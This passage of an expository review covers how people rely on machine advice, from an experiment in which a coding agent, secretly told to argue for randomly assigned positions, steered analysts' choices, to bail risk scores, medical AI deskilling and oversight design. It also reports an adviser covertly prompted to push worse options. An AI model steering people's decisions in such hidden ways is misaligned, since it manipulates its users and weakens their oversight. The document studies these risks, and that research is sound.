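The result is the same if one option is more popular. If 96% chose X when the agent favoured X and 24% chose X when it favoured Y, people followed the agent 96% and 76% of the time, an average of 86%. The effect is again 96 − 24 = 72 points. In general, when the coin is fair, the effect is twice the average rate of following minus 100.

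If the agent never drives anyone towards the option it argues against, the 72 points also mean that in 72 decisions out of 100, the analyst would have chosen differently if the coin had landed the other way. In the other 28, the analyst would have made the same choice regardless, and the coin happened to match it in half of them. Those 14 matches and the 72 decisions that depended on the coin make up the 86.

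### Fifty analysts and a hidden preference

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that in such work the agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by asking 50 analysts to work for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. All the analysts practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention changes.

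The analysts' client was a fictional farming cooperative called Greenfields, which offered its members a paid advisory service that about 40% had signed up for. The board wanted to know whether to roll the service out to every farm or discontinue it. It had set a threshold of a 3% to 4% rise in productivity, approximately, but had not defined productivity. Each analyst therefore had to settle four questions before making a recommendation, and each question had two defensible answers.

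| Question | One answer | The other answer | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as productivity? | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How much should each farm count? | All farms equally | Bigger producers more | 90% |
| How should the analyst compare farms? | By how much each group changed over time | Directly, with statistical adjustments for their differences | 82% |
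| Which farms should the estimate cover? | Those that signed up | The whole membership | 81% |

For each analyst, a virtual coin toss set which answer the agent would favour on each question, and a fifth toss set whether it would favour rolling the service out or ending it. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat these preferences as its own, raise them when the work reached the relevant point, and make the strongest case the data allowed. The instructions prohibited it from lying, inventing data or hiding unwelcome results, and allowed it to change its position if the evidence clearly went against it. The analysts did not know about the instructions, and according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, none of them guessed.

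The researchers deliberately chose questions without a right answer. Most research on reliance measures whether people follow wrong advice or reject right advice, which requires knowing which advice is right. With these questions, nobody could call an analyst's choice over-reliance, but the researchers could still measure whether the agent had changed that choice.

### The four registered estimates

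Before analysing the results, the researchers registered four quantities they would estimate. The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the agent's preference made no difference.

| What the agent's preference might change | Estimated effect, in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The choice on the four analytical questions | +72 | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
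| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| Switching sides after taking a position | +53 | below 0.001 |

The first estimate is the most certain. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports its 95% confidence interval as 60 to 83 points in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), so even at the low end, the agent's preference determined most of these choices.

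The second and third results are much less certain. Of the analysts whose agent favoured rolling the service out, 54% recommended a rollout, compared with 36% of those whose agent opposed it. With about 25 analysts on each side, a simple comparison of those shares has a margin of error of about 27 points either way, so the true effect could be zero or more than 40 points. The third result is similarly uncertain. It would matter a good deal if it were real, because an analyst who recommends a policy against their own numbers has let the agent overrule the evidence.

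The fourth concerns analysts who had committed to a choice before the agent gave its view, which happened in only 38 of the 200 analytical decisions. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed, which fits 12 switches in 20 cases and 1 in 18. The gap is too wide to be chance, but its exact size depends on about a dozen switches. One came from an analyst who had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. The agent wrote the code, then argued for changing the plan on two of the questions. The analyst agreed, typing, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

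More often, the analyst had no position to abandon. In 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference first, and in 39% the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, in which the first figure mentioned in a meeting tends to pull later ones towards it.

### How the early choices settled the last one

The agent's four analytical preferences, without the fifth, correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The weak effect on the final recommendation is therefore poor evidence that the analysts let the agent handle technical matters and kept the real decision for themselves.

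The board's threshold explains how this could happen. Each of the four choices could change the estimated gain by several percentage points. If yield per hectare gave a gain of 5% and yield per unit of cost gave 2%, whoever picked the measure would also have determined the recommendation, leaving the analyst little to judge when writing it. The 82% deserves some caution because the researchers had not registered this analysis, and a model fitted to so few people can look more accurate than it is.

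The result therefore depends heavily on where a researcher applies the test. If the bed service randomised only the program's final proposals, it might find that the officer often overrides them and conclude that she is in charge. To measure the rest of the program's influence, it would also have to vary the survival estimates, the ten-point cutoff and the rule that ranks patients by gain.

### What the analysts said afterwards

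After finishing, the analysts answered a questionnaire without access to their conversations with the agent. They recalled most of their choices accurately. When asked why they had picked one option over the other, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

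The two groups also reported similar confidence. On a scale from 0 (no better than a coin toss) to 100 (willing to stake a professional reputation on it), analysts who had followed the agent on all four questions averaged 71, while those who had departed from it at least once averaged 73.

The questionnaire asked for reasons, and an analyst persuaded by a good argument will give that argument as the reason, as most people do with something they learned from a colleague. The 15% therefore does not show that analysts failed to own up to the agent's influence. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether their analysts were persuaded or simply went along. Either way, the answers show that a manager cannot find out how much the agent mattered by asking the analysts. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, draws the same conclusion about asking people to disclose their use of AI.

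### How far the trial reaches

The trial was small, with 50 participants and one task. The data were synthetic and the client was fictional, so no farmer would lose anything if an analyst chose badly. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and just under a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. An agronomist with strong views about yield might have been harder to influence. The researchers found no reliable sign that more experienced analysts were less affected, but with so few participants they could have missed a fairly large difference.

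The researchers also instructed the agent to take sides, so the 86% figure doesn't estimate how often people follow an ordinary agent. An ordinary agent still has preferences, though it may argue for them less insistently. When the researchers assigned none, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

Joren and Tamkin work for Anthropic, and Herdağdelen was in its fellowship programme. The main finding is awkward for a company that sells the agent, so a bias in the company's favour would probably have made the effect look smaller. The researchers also registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the assurance that a registered plan normally gives.

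A secondary comparison favors the product but is weaker evidence. Eleven other analysts did the task without AI. Six of them made serious errors of method or coding, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used the agent. But these eleven had chosen to work without AI, so they may also have differed from the others in skill.

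### Is it harmless to defer?

A sceptic could accept all these numbers and still be unconcerned. Both options were defensible, so an analyst who chose the agent's preferred option made no mistake. The agent argued honestly, and following it saved time. Nobody would call it misconduct if a junior analyst adopted a senior colleague's preferred method, which is much the same thing.

This is largely right about the accuracy of a single report, but less convincing about the choices themselves, because two defensible options can lead to different results. An estimate for the farms that signed up answers a different question from an estimate for the whole membership, and which question matters depends on what the board wants. If the coin leads one analyst to recommend ending the service and another to recommend expanding it, the difference matters to the farmers. Turner worries that an analysis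 can look sound, and contain no errors for a reviewer to find, while resting on choices its author barely considered.

The objection weakens further when many people use the same model. Suppose ten teams assess the advisory service separately and all recommend expanding it. If each team had chosen its own methods, their agreement would be good evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of method. But an analyst who follows the agent 86% of the time, independently on each question, will match it on all four questions about 55% of the time, compared with about 6% for an analyst who chose by coin toss. Ten teams using the same model could therefore agree because of its defaults. According to a second report from the same Chinese site, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, especially in reviews of AI safety, whose value depends on the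 reviewers' independence.

The sceptic also assumes that the options are equally good, which the person following the advice may be unable to check. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 participants considered everyday problems, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to criticism at work. Each problem had one best option and three worse ones. Some participants consulted an AI adviser with a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, which raised the preference for worse options by up to 38 points in the financial problems and 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial problems, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants still called the two kinds of misleading adviser helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral one.

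The participants were ordinary consumers facing a deceptive adviser, so the experiment does not show that the analysts would have followed bad statistical advice. It does show that people can be swayed just as unknowingly when the options are not equally good. Deferring to a machine is therefore harmless only as long as someone has made sure that its recommendations are harmless.

### Reading the transcripts instead

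Randomised trials are expensive, and most organisations will never run one. Another method is to read the record of the work and note who made each decision. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) did this for about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write). It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic concludes from this that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it.

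Claude took more actions between instructions when it made more of the decisions. It took about eight in sessions where the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. But long runs of unsupervised work don't necessarily mean that the user has lost control. Sessions by users whom the classifier rated as experts had about 12 actions per instruction, while novices' sessions had five. Experts can probably say precisely what they want and let Claude carry it out.

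The method's great advantage is that it covers real work by thousands of times as many people as the analyst trial. Its weakness is that a transcript shows who stated a decision, and that person may have got it from the machine. If Claude explains why yield per hectare is the better measure and the user replies, "Use yield per hectare," a classifier could reasonably attribute the decision to the user, who gave the instruction and was free to give another. It is also a planning decision, the kind that users mostly keep for themselves. Yet in the trial, 92% of analysts went with the agent on this question, and most of them would have given the opposite instruction if the agent had had the opposite preference.

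The 70% and the 72 points can both be correct, even for the same people, because they measure different things. The 70% counts decisions by who announced them, while the 72 points estimates how many decisions would have been different if the advice had been different. The 70% also gives every decision equal weight, so choosing the measure of productivity counts no more than a minor decision about approach, even though it may determine the recommendation.

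A transcript also omits options that nobody raised. If the bed program's decisions were logged this way, the log would record that the officer approved two transfers but would contain no decision about patient E, whom the filter had removed. Attribution can also understate the user's role. A user who has written detailed standing instructions for the agent has shaped many execution decisions that the classifier may attribute to Claude.

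Anthropic acknowledges that all its classifications depend on a model's reading of the transcript. It checked some of them against automatic records, and more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did contain code changes. This helps verify what kind of work took place, but no automatic record exists of who influenced whom. The study also excludes sessions in which the agent ran without a person in the conversation, where the user's share of decisions would presumably be lower.

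### Risk scores in a Wisconsin court

The counterfactual test can also work outside the laboratory, on officials making real decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised study of the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores for arrested people. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the scores and how the court tested them.

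The assessment consists of two six-point scores, one for the risk that the person will fail to appear in court and one for the risk of a new crime. It also includes a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. A formula calculates all three from the person's age and roughly eight facts about their criminal history, without using race or gender. A set of rules then turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge may accept, modify or ignore.

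Court staff calculated the scores for every case, but the case number determined whether the judge received them. A court employee gave out the numbers in order of arrival, so the assignment was effectively random. It ran for 30 months between 2017 and 2019. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) explains that at a first hearing, the judge had to choose between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail, which the person must pay to get out. The judge could also add conditions such as drug testing.

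Providing the scores had little overall effect on the judges' decisions, but there were tentative signs that it made the judges more lenient with women and stricter with men whom the scores rated as risky.

This result need not contradict the analyst trial, because the two studies varied different things. The analysts' agents argued for opposite options, whereas the Dane County judges either received the scores or didn't. A score that confirms what a judge already thinks doesn't change the decision, and these scores largely summarised a criminal record that the judge could consult anyway. Unlike the analysts, the judges also had no agent arguing back at them.

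An average can also hide changes that cancel out. If the scores led judges to impose cash bail on five more people in every hundred and to spare five others, the overall rate would stay the same even though ten decisions had changed. The tentative difference between men and women could produce this effect. A small average effect is therefore good evidence that the scores did not make the court harsher or more lenient overall, but weaker evidence that judges ignored them.

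The same judges saw some cases with scores and others without. A judge who has learned from the scores that an old missed hearing matters little, for example, may apply that lesson to cases without scores, which would make the two groups of cases look more alike than they should. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to examine how judges' habits could distort such results. It divided the cases with scores among simulated judges, gave those judges various biases, and calculated how far the measured effect moved from the original one.

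Courts also differ in how much information judges have besides the scores. *Triage Score* (2026) draws on a sister experiment in four Utah counties, where judges made the first decision about release from paper files, without a live hearing. They saw the charges, a police statement, any criminal history they chose to look up and, in randomly selected cases, the scores. The researchers also obtained the files, so they could examine nearly everything a judge saw when deciding. Few studies of machine advice can do that, but a bed service could do it easily by saving what was on the officer's screen each time she clicked "approve".

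## Why people follow or reject machine advice

Risk scores barely changed the average decision of judges in Dane County, while most analysts in the Greenfields trial followed their agent. People's opinions of the machine, which are separate from how they use its advice, explain part of this difference.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help when the person could lose something if it doesn't, while reliance is an action. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it and reliance by recording their choices. The duty officer may distrust the bed program and still approve its list because nine calls are waiting. She may also trust it and still swap two patients because a ward has told her something that isn't in the program's data.

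Fear of being sued can also give doctors a reason to follow machine advice that they doubt. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI could face a greater risk of losing a malpractice suit.

People's reliance on a machine is best judged by whether it matches the evidence they have when they decide. Ideally they would follow all right advice and reject all wrong advice, but nobody can do this every time, and a person who could would hardly need advice. If a machine is right 90% of the time and nothing shows which advice is wrong, it is sensible to accept all of it, even though one recommendation in ten will be wrong. Accepting all of it would be careless if the mistakes clustered in cases with missing measurements and the screen marked those cases.

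### Automation bias, complacency and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it, or without looking for such evidence. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast) with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

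| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every radiologist had the images, which contained the evidence that the suggestions were wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these mammograms right. The researchers invented the suggestions, so the figures do not show how often a real product misleads its users. Automation bias also occurs in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and the error led to unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

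Complacency means checking a machine less because it has worked well. It is a lapse of attention, so it can set in long before the machine makes a mistake. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, for example, the recruiters who had the better AI spent less time on each résumé.

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use a machine's advice even when it is better than the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They had seen the model make mistakes, which they forgave less readily than a person's.

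The same person can show both automation bias and aversion. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians often dismiss accurate recommendations that contradict their first impression and accept wrong ones that agree with it. If a service only told its officers to be more sceptical, they might therefore reject more good advice without rejecting much more of the bad.

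### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained how a good machine can leave people less able to supervise it. She was writing about industrial plants that ran automatically until something went wrong, when a human operator had to take over.

1. Designers automate what they know how to automate, which is mostly routine. The operator keeps "an arbitrary collection of tasks".
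2. The operator gets less practice. A skilled operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After long enough spent monitoring, a formerly skilled operator may perform like a novice.
3. The operator also loses track of the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone whom an alarm summons has no such time.
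4. The machine fails, usually in unusual conditions. The operator now needs more skill than average and has less.

Having people monitor the machine does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has stopped working.

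An organisation installs a machine because it decides better or faster than people can. If it does, a person asked to check the machine cannot check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, using the same judgement that the organisation had found inadequate. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and the duty officer would face it on a night with twenty patients and eight beds.

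These problems get worse as the machine improves, because the operator practises less and has more reason to stop watching. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. She also expected the problems to be delayed, because the first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand and still relied on those skills, which their successors would never acquire. The person who replaces the duty officer in ten years may lack her long experience of intensive care, having spent most of a career approving lists.

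Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched it to manual control. This looks like algorithm aversion, and it may have made the plant less efficient. But running the plant manually also gave the operators the practice they would need in an emergency, so resisting a machine is not always a mistake.

In her paper, she argues from earlier studies and reports no experiment of her own. She predicts that people will fail to notice when a reliable machine goes wrong and that their own skills will decline as they use it. Researchers can test these two predictions separately.

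### Forty heart sounds

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the first prediction. They asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with recommendations from an AI system. They told the participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited the recommendations by hand so that nine of the first ten were right, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, as a further clue that the system had malfunctioned.

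Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. This second design is a cognitive forcing technique, which makes people think before they can rely on the machine.

The physicians' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Each sound had two possible answers and every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the physicians must have followed about 42% of those recommendations. In the first block, they would have scored 90% by always agreeing with the system, so they must have rejected some correct advice.

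Judging before seeing the recommendation did not help the physicians. The two groups did about equally well across all four blocks, and in the last block those who judged first averaged 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, a simple comparison of those averages has a margin of error of about 14 points, which is slightly larger than the gap between them. The trial is therefore poor evidence that the technique does harm, though it is decent evidence that it failed here.

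The unassisted accuracy of the group that judged first served as a baseline. It stayed steady throughout, so the sounds had not become harder. From the second block on, the physicians were less accurate with the recommendations than this baseline. Many in the group that judged first must have answered correctly and then changed their answers because of the machine's recommendation.

The physicians' ratings suggest why. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average trust in the system fell from 3.40 to 3.03, so they were still about neutral on a system that was now wrong every time. Their confidence in their own answers fell by a similar amount, from 3.39 to 3.04, and started falling sooner. In the group that judged before seeing the recommendation, confidence in those initial judgments fell even though their accuracy had not. When the physicians disagreed with the machine, they seem to have doubted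 themselves before they doubted it. Schlicker and colleagues present this explanation as tentative, and suggest that the advertised 96% may have encouraged the self-doubt.

Only six of the 48 reported afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 said yes.

The decline was hard to notice because the published procedure includes no feedback after each answer, so the physicians had to trust their own ears over the machine. They also heard only ten sounds at each level of reliability, which is few for telling a 60% system from a 50% one. Hospital staff have other information about a patient and may later learn who was ill, but they may also be tired and face malfunctions subtler than a system that is always wrong. The design also does not separate the effect of the wrong advice in the last block from that of the mismatched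 pictures.

### Polish and Norwegian colonoscopies

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of the doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 Polish doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their four centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it or not depending on the date. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 cases in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6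 to 10.5).

Detection without AI fell after AI arrived, by more than chance would easily explain. The study cannot establish that AI caused the fall, because it compared two periods at the same centres and had no centres that went without AI. Anything else that changed that winter could have caused it. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers still found that the odds of detection were 31% lower, but they could not adjust for factors they had not recorded. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) points out that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects detection. It is also unclear whether all the later patients were assigned to an examination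 without AI at random.

According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, examinations with AI in the later period had a detection rate of 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before AI arrived. This is hard to interpret because AI has raised detection by about eight points on average in randomised trials. Either the doctors had declined so much that AI could not make up the loss, or there were fewer adenomas to find that winter, which would explain part of the drop without any change in the doctors.

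If AI was the cause, three months of part-time use still seems a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of nearly 28 years. The doctors may instead have got used to a program that pointed things out, and so searched less thoroughly. Zhou cites an experiment in which people's eyes travelled less far across colonoscopy videos when AI was marking them. Such complacency would have carried over into the days without AI, and it should fade once the AI is gone.

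In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured the share of 5,013 examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
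|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The researchers found no reliable difference between the first and last phases in either group. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of detection to a 12% rise. A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate therefore looks unlikely, though a smaller one is possible. The evidence on the inexperienced doctors is weaker because one of them did only 14 examinations in the last phase. They had all gained many months of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss.

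Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. An effect that wears off after doctors stop using AI would therefore appear only in the Polish study. The Polish situation is more relevant for patients, because a hospital that buys such a system will normally keep using it and needs its doctors to cope when it breaks.

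AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors. Pedersen and colleagues wonder whether some of them were averse to it, and report that some found its sound signal disturbing. The doctors may also have had little to gain from it.

### What the trials say about remedies

Having a machine explain its advice reduces over-reliance only if the explanation helps people tell right advice from wrong. In experiments published in 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people tasks such as answering law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. If the bed program justified every proposal in fluent prose, the officer might approve more transfers, both good and bad.

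Confidence displays have a somewhat better record. In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy asked people to predict strangers' incomes with an AI's help. Showing the AI's confidence in each prediction helped people trust it more when it was more reliable, but did not make their final predictions more accurate. A low confidence rating is of little use to people who have no information beyond what the machine has. It would be more useful to the officer, who can telephone the ward. A general warning is less useful than a figure for each case. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

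Trials have had mixed results when people make their own judgement before seeing a machine's advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several designs meant to force people to think about an AI's suggestions as they chose healthier ingredients for meals. One design made people decide before they saw the suggestion. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations, but people disliked the most effective ones. The heart-sound trial found no such benefit, and in the Greenfields trial the few analysts who had already taken a position gave it up 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Judging first reduces over-reliance only if people are willing to keep their judgement when the machine disagrees. It also takes time. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made results worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then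 had to check the computer too.

Asking people for their own judgement first is still useful because it keeps them in practice and records what they thought before the machine influenced them. If the officer noted her own plan each night before opening the program's list, the service could count how often the list changed her mind and check whether the changes were for the better.

Training can mean teaching people about AI or keeping them practised at the task. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which all the physicians had been taught how to use AI. Those who received some flawed recommendations still diagnosed less accurately than those who received only sound ones. The training therefore did not fully protect them from flawed advice, but the trial cannot show how much it helped because there was no untrained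 group.

For the second kind, Bainbridge recommended that operators briefly run the plant by hand in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. She conceded that a simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has foreseen. She also thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend her idea to the field's standard remedies, including training, procedures and design, any of which can add to the problem it was meant to solve.

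### Do AI agents weaken their own overseers?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

1. Agents take many steps and can do costly or irreversible things. Testing beforehand and checking the output afterwards will not catch every error, so somebody has to supervise them as they work.
2. That person needs attention, a grasp of what the agent is doing, critical judgement and skill in the underlying work.
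3. Extended use of AI weakens these abilities. People tire of approving requests, think less critically and stop practising.
4. Developers and employers currently do little to prevent this.
5. Oversight as now practised therefore "degrades the overseer".

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour agents that produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make users even less careful. The loop is plausible, but they offer no experiment that shows it happening.

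The heart-sound trial supports the conclusion that a person's presence is a weak safeguard, but it fits the third premise less well. The physicians' unaided accuracy never declined, and they failed as overseers within 40 sounds, too quickly for a loss of skill to be the cause. The failure looks more like deference to a machine with a good reputation, which would affect even a well-rested expert on the first day.

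The third premise needs evidence of decline over time, and that evidence is mixed. The Polish study suggests a decline, while the Norwegian one finds no lasting loss. Mitchell and colleagues warn that trainees who learn a task with AI may never develop the basic skills. However, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI detection did better in their later colonoscopies, though they studied only six doctors and relied on existing records. Mitchell and colleagues also cite recordings of brain activity that showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that those people would be worse at supervising one.

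Colonoscopy may also be a weak test of the premise, because a doctor with AI still steers the camera, looks at the bowel and removes the growths, so most of the practice continues. Someone who supervises a coding agent may stop writing code altogether, which is much closer to the position of Bainbridge's operator. The premise could be true of coding agents even if it turned out to be false of colonoscopy, but no study of comparable size has yet measured programmers' unaided skill before and after a long period of supervising agents.

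Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action when a plan is already running. This difference shows that adapting will be harder, but not that people will fail to adapt.

From their fourth premise they derive a long list of remedies. Several, such as recording one's own view first, depend on the overseer's judgement at the moment of decision, and the heart-sound trial gives little reason to rely on that. Others work even when the overseer is inattentive. An employer can rotate people between assisted and unassisted work, have someone else audit past decisions, or track whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant. The duty officer's forty seconds would show up in such a record, but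 a short review could equally mean that the program had improved and needed less correction.

An organisation could settle that question by planting known errors among the machine's proposals and checking whether the overseer catches them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, and suggest a break or retraining for anyone who misses too many. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the computer. The bed service could limit the damage by planting few errors, telling the officers that it does so, and blocking each planted transfer before an ambulance can leave. Some loss of trust might even be welcome, provided the officers did not also start rejecting good proposals, so the service would have to count those rejections.

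## When a person and a machine together do better than either

The bed service can work out whether an officer and the program do better together than either would alone if it counts both the errors she catches and the good proposals she rejects. Doing better together than either alone is called complementarity, or synergy by some authors. It is harder to achieve than augmentation, which means only that the person with the machine does better than the person alone.

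Suppose the service asks whether each of 1,000 patients will need intensive care within a day. The officer answers first, then sees the program's answer and makes a final decision. The service later learns the right answers.

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 740 | 60 |
| Officer wrong | 160 | 40 |

The officer alone is correct for 800 patients, the program alone for 900, and the two together for 880. This is augmentation, because the officer gets 80 more patients right with the program's help, but it is not complementarity, because the pair does worse than the program alone. A service that compared the pair only with the officer would report a success, even though following the program every time would have given 20 more correct answers.

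### The eight reliance patterns

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) trace such shortfalls by sorting decisions into eight "reliance patterns". Each pattern has three digits, which show whether the person's first answer, the machine's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0).

| Pattern | What happened | Cases in the example |
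|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both were right, and the officer kept the answer | 740 |
| 110 | Both were right, but she changed the answer | 0 |
| 101 | She was right and overrode wrong advice (a correct override) | 30 |
| 100 | She was right but gave way to wrong advice | 30 |
| 011 | She was wrong and accepted right advice | 110 |
| 010 | She was wrong and overrode right advice (a harmful override) | 50 |
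| 001 | Both were wrong, but she changed the answer | 0 |
| 000 | Both were wrong, and she kept the answer | 40 |

The paper's own labels need some care. It calls pattern 011 "beneficial over-reliance", although most researchers reserve "over-reliance" for following wrong advice.

### The override condition

Assume, as in the example, that the officer never departs from an answer she and the program share, so patterns 110 and 001 never occur. The pair's score and the program's score then have most of their right answers in common:

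- Pair: 111 + 011 + 101 = 740 + 110 + 30 = 880
- Program: 111 + 011 + 010 = 740 + 110 + 50 = 900
- Difference: 101 − 010 = 30 − 50 = −20

The pair therefore beats the machine only if correct overrides outnumber harmful ones. The same subtraction comparing the pair with the officer alone gives 011 − 100, or 110 − 30 = 80, so the pair beats the officer only if the machine's advice corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

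Complementarity means that a person and a machine together are more accurate than either alone, so the pair has to beat only the more accurate of the two. If that is the machine, the result depends on whether the person's overrides improve on the machine's decisions. If the person is more accurate, it depends on whether the machine's corrections improve on the person's.

The officer in the example is fairly good at choosing when to override. She and the program disagree on 220 patients, and she overrides it for 80 of them. If she had picked those 80 at random, about 22 of her overrides would have been correct, but 30 were. That is still less than half. Because the program is right in 73% of their disagreements, she has to choose much better than chance for her overrides to improve on the program's decisions.

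A more accurate program would be harder for the officer to improve on. Suppose an upgrade cuts the number of patients about whom only the officer is right from 60 to 20. Even if she corrected the program on all 20, wrongly overriding it for 20 others would cancel the gain.

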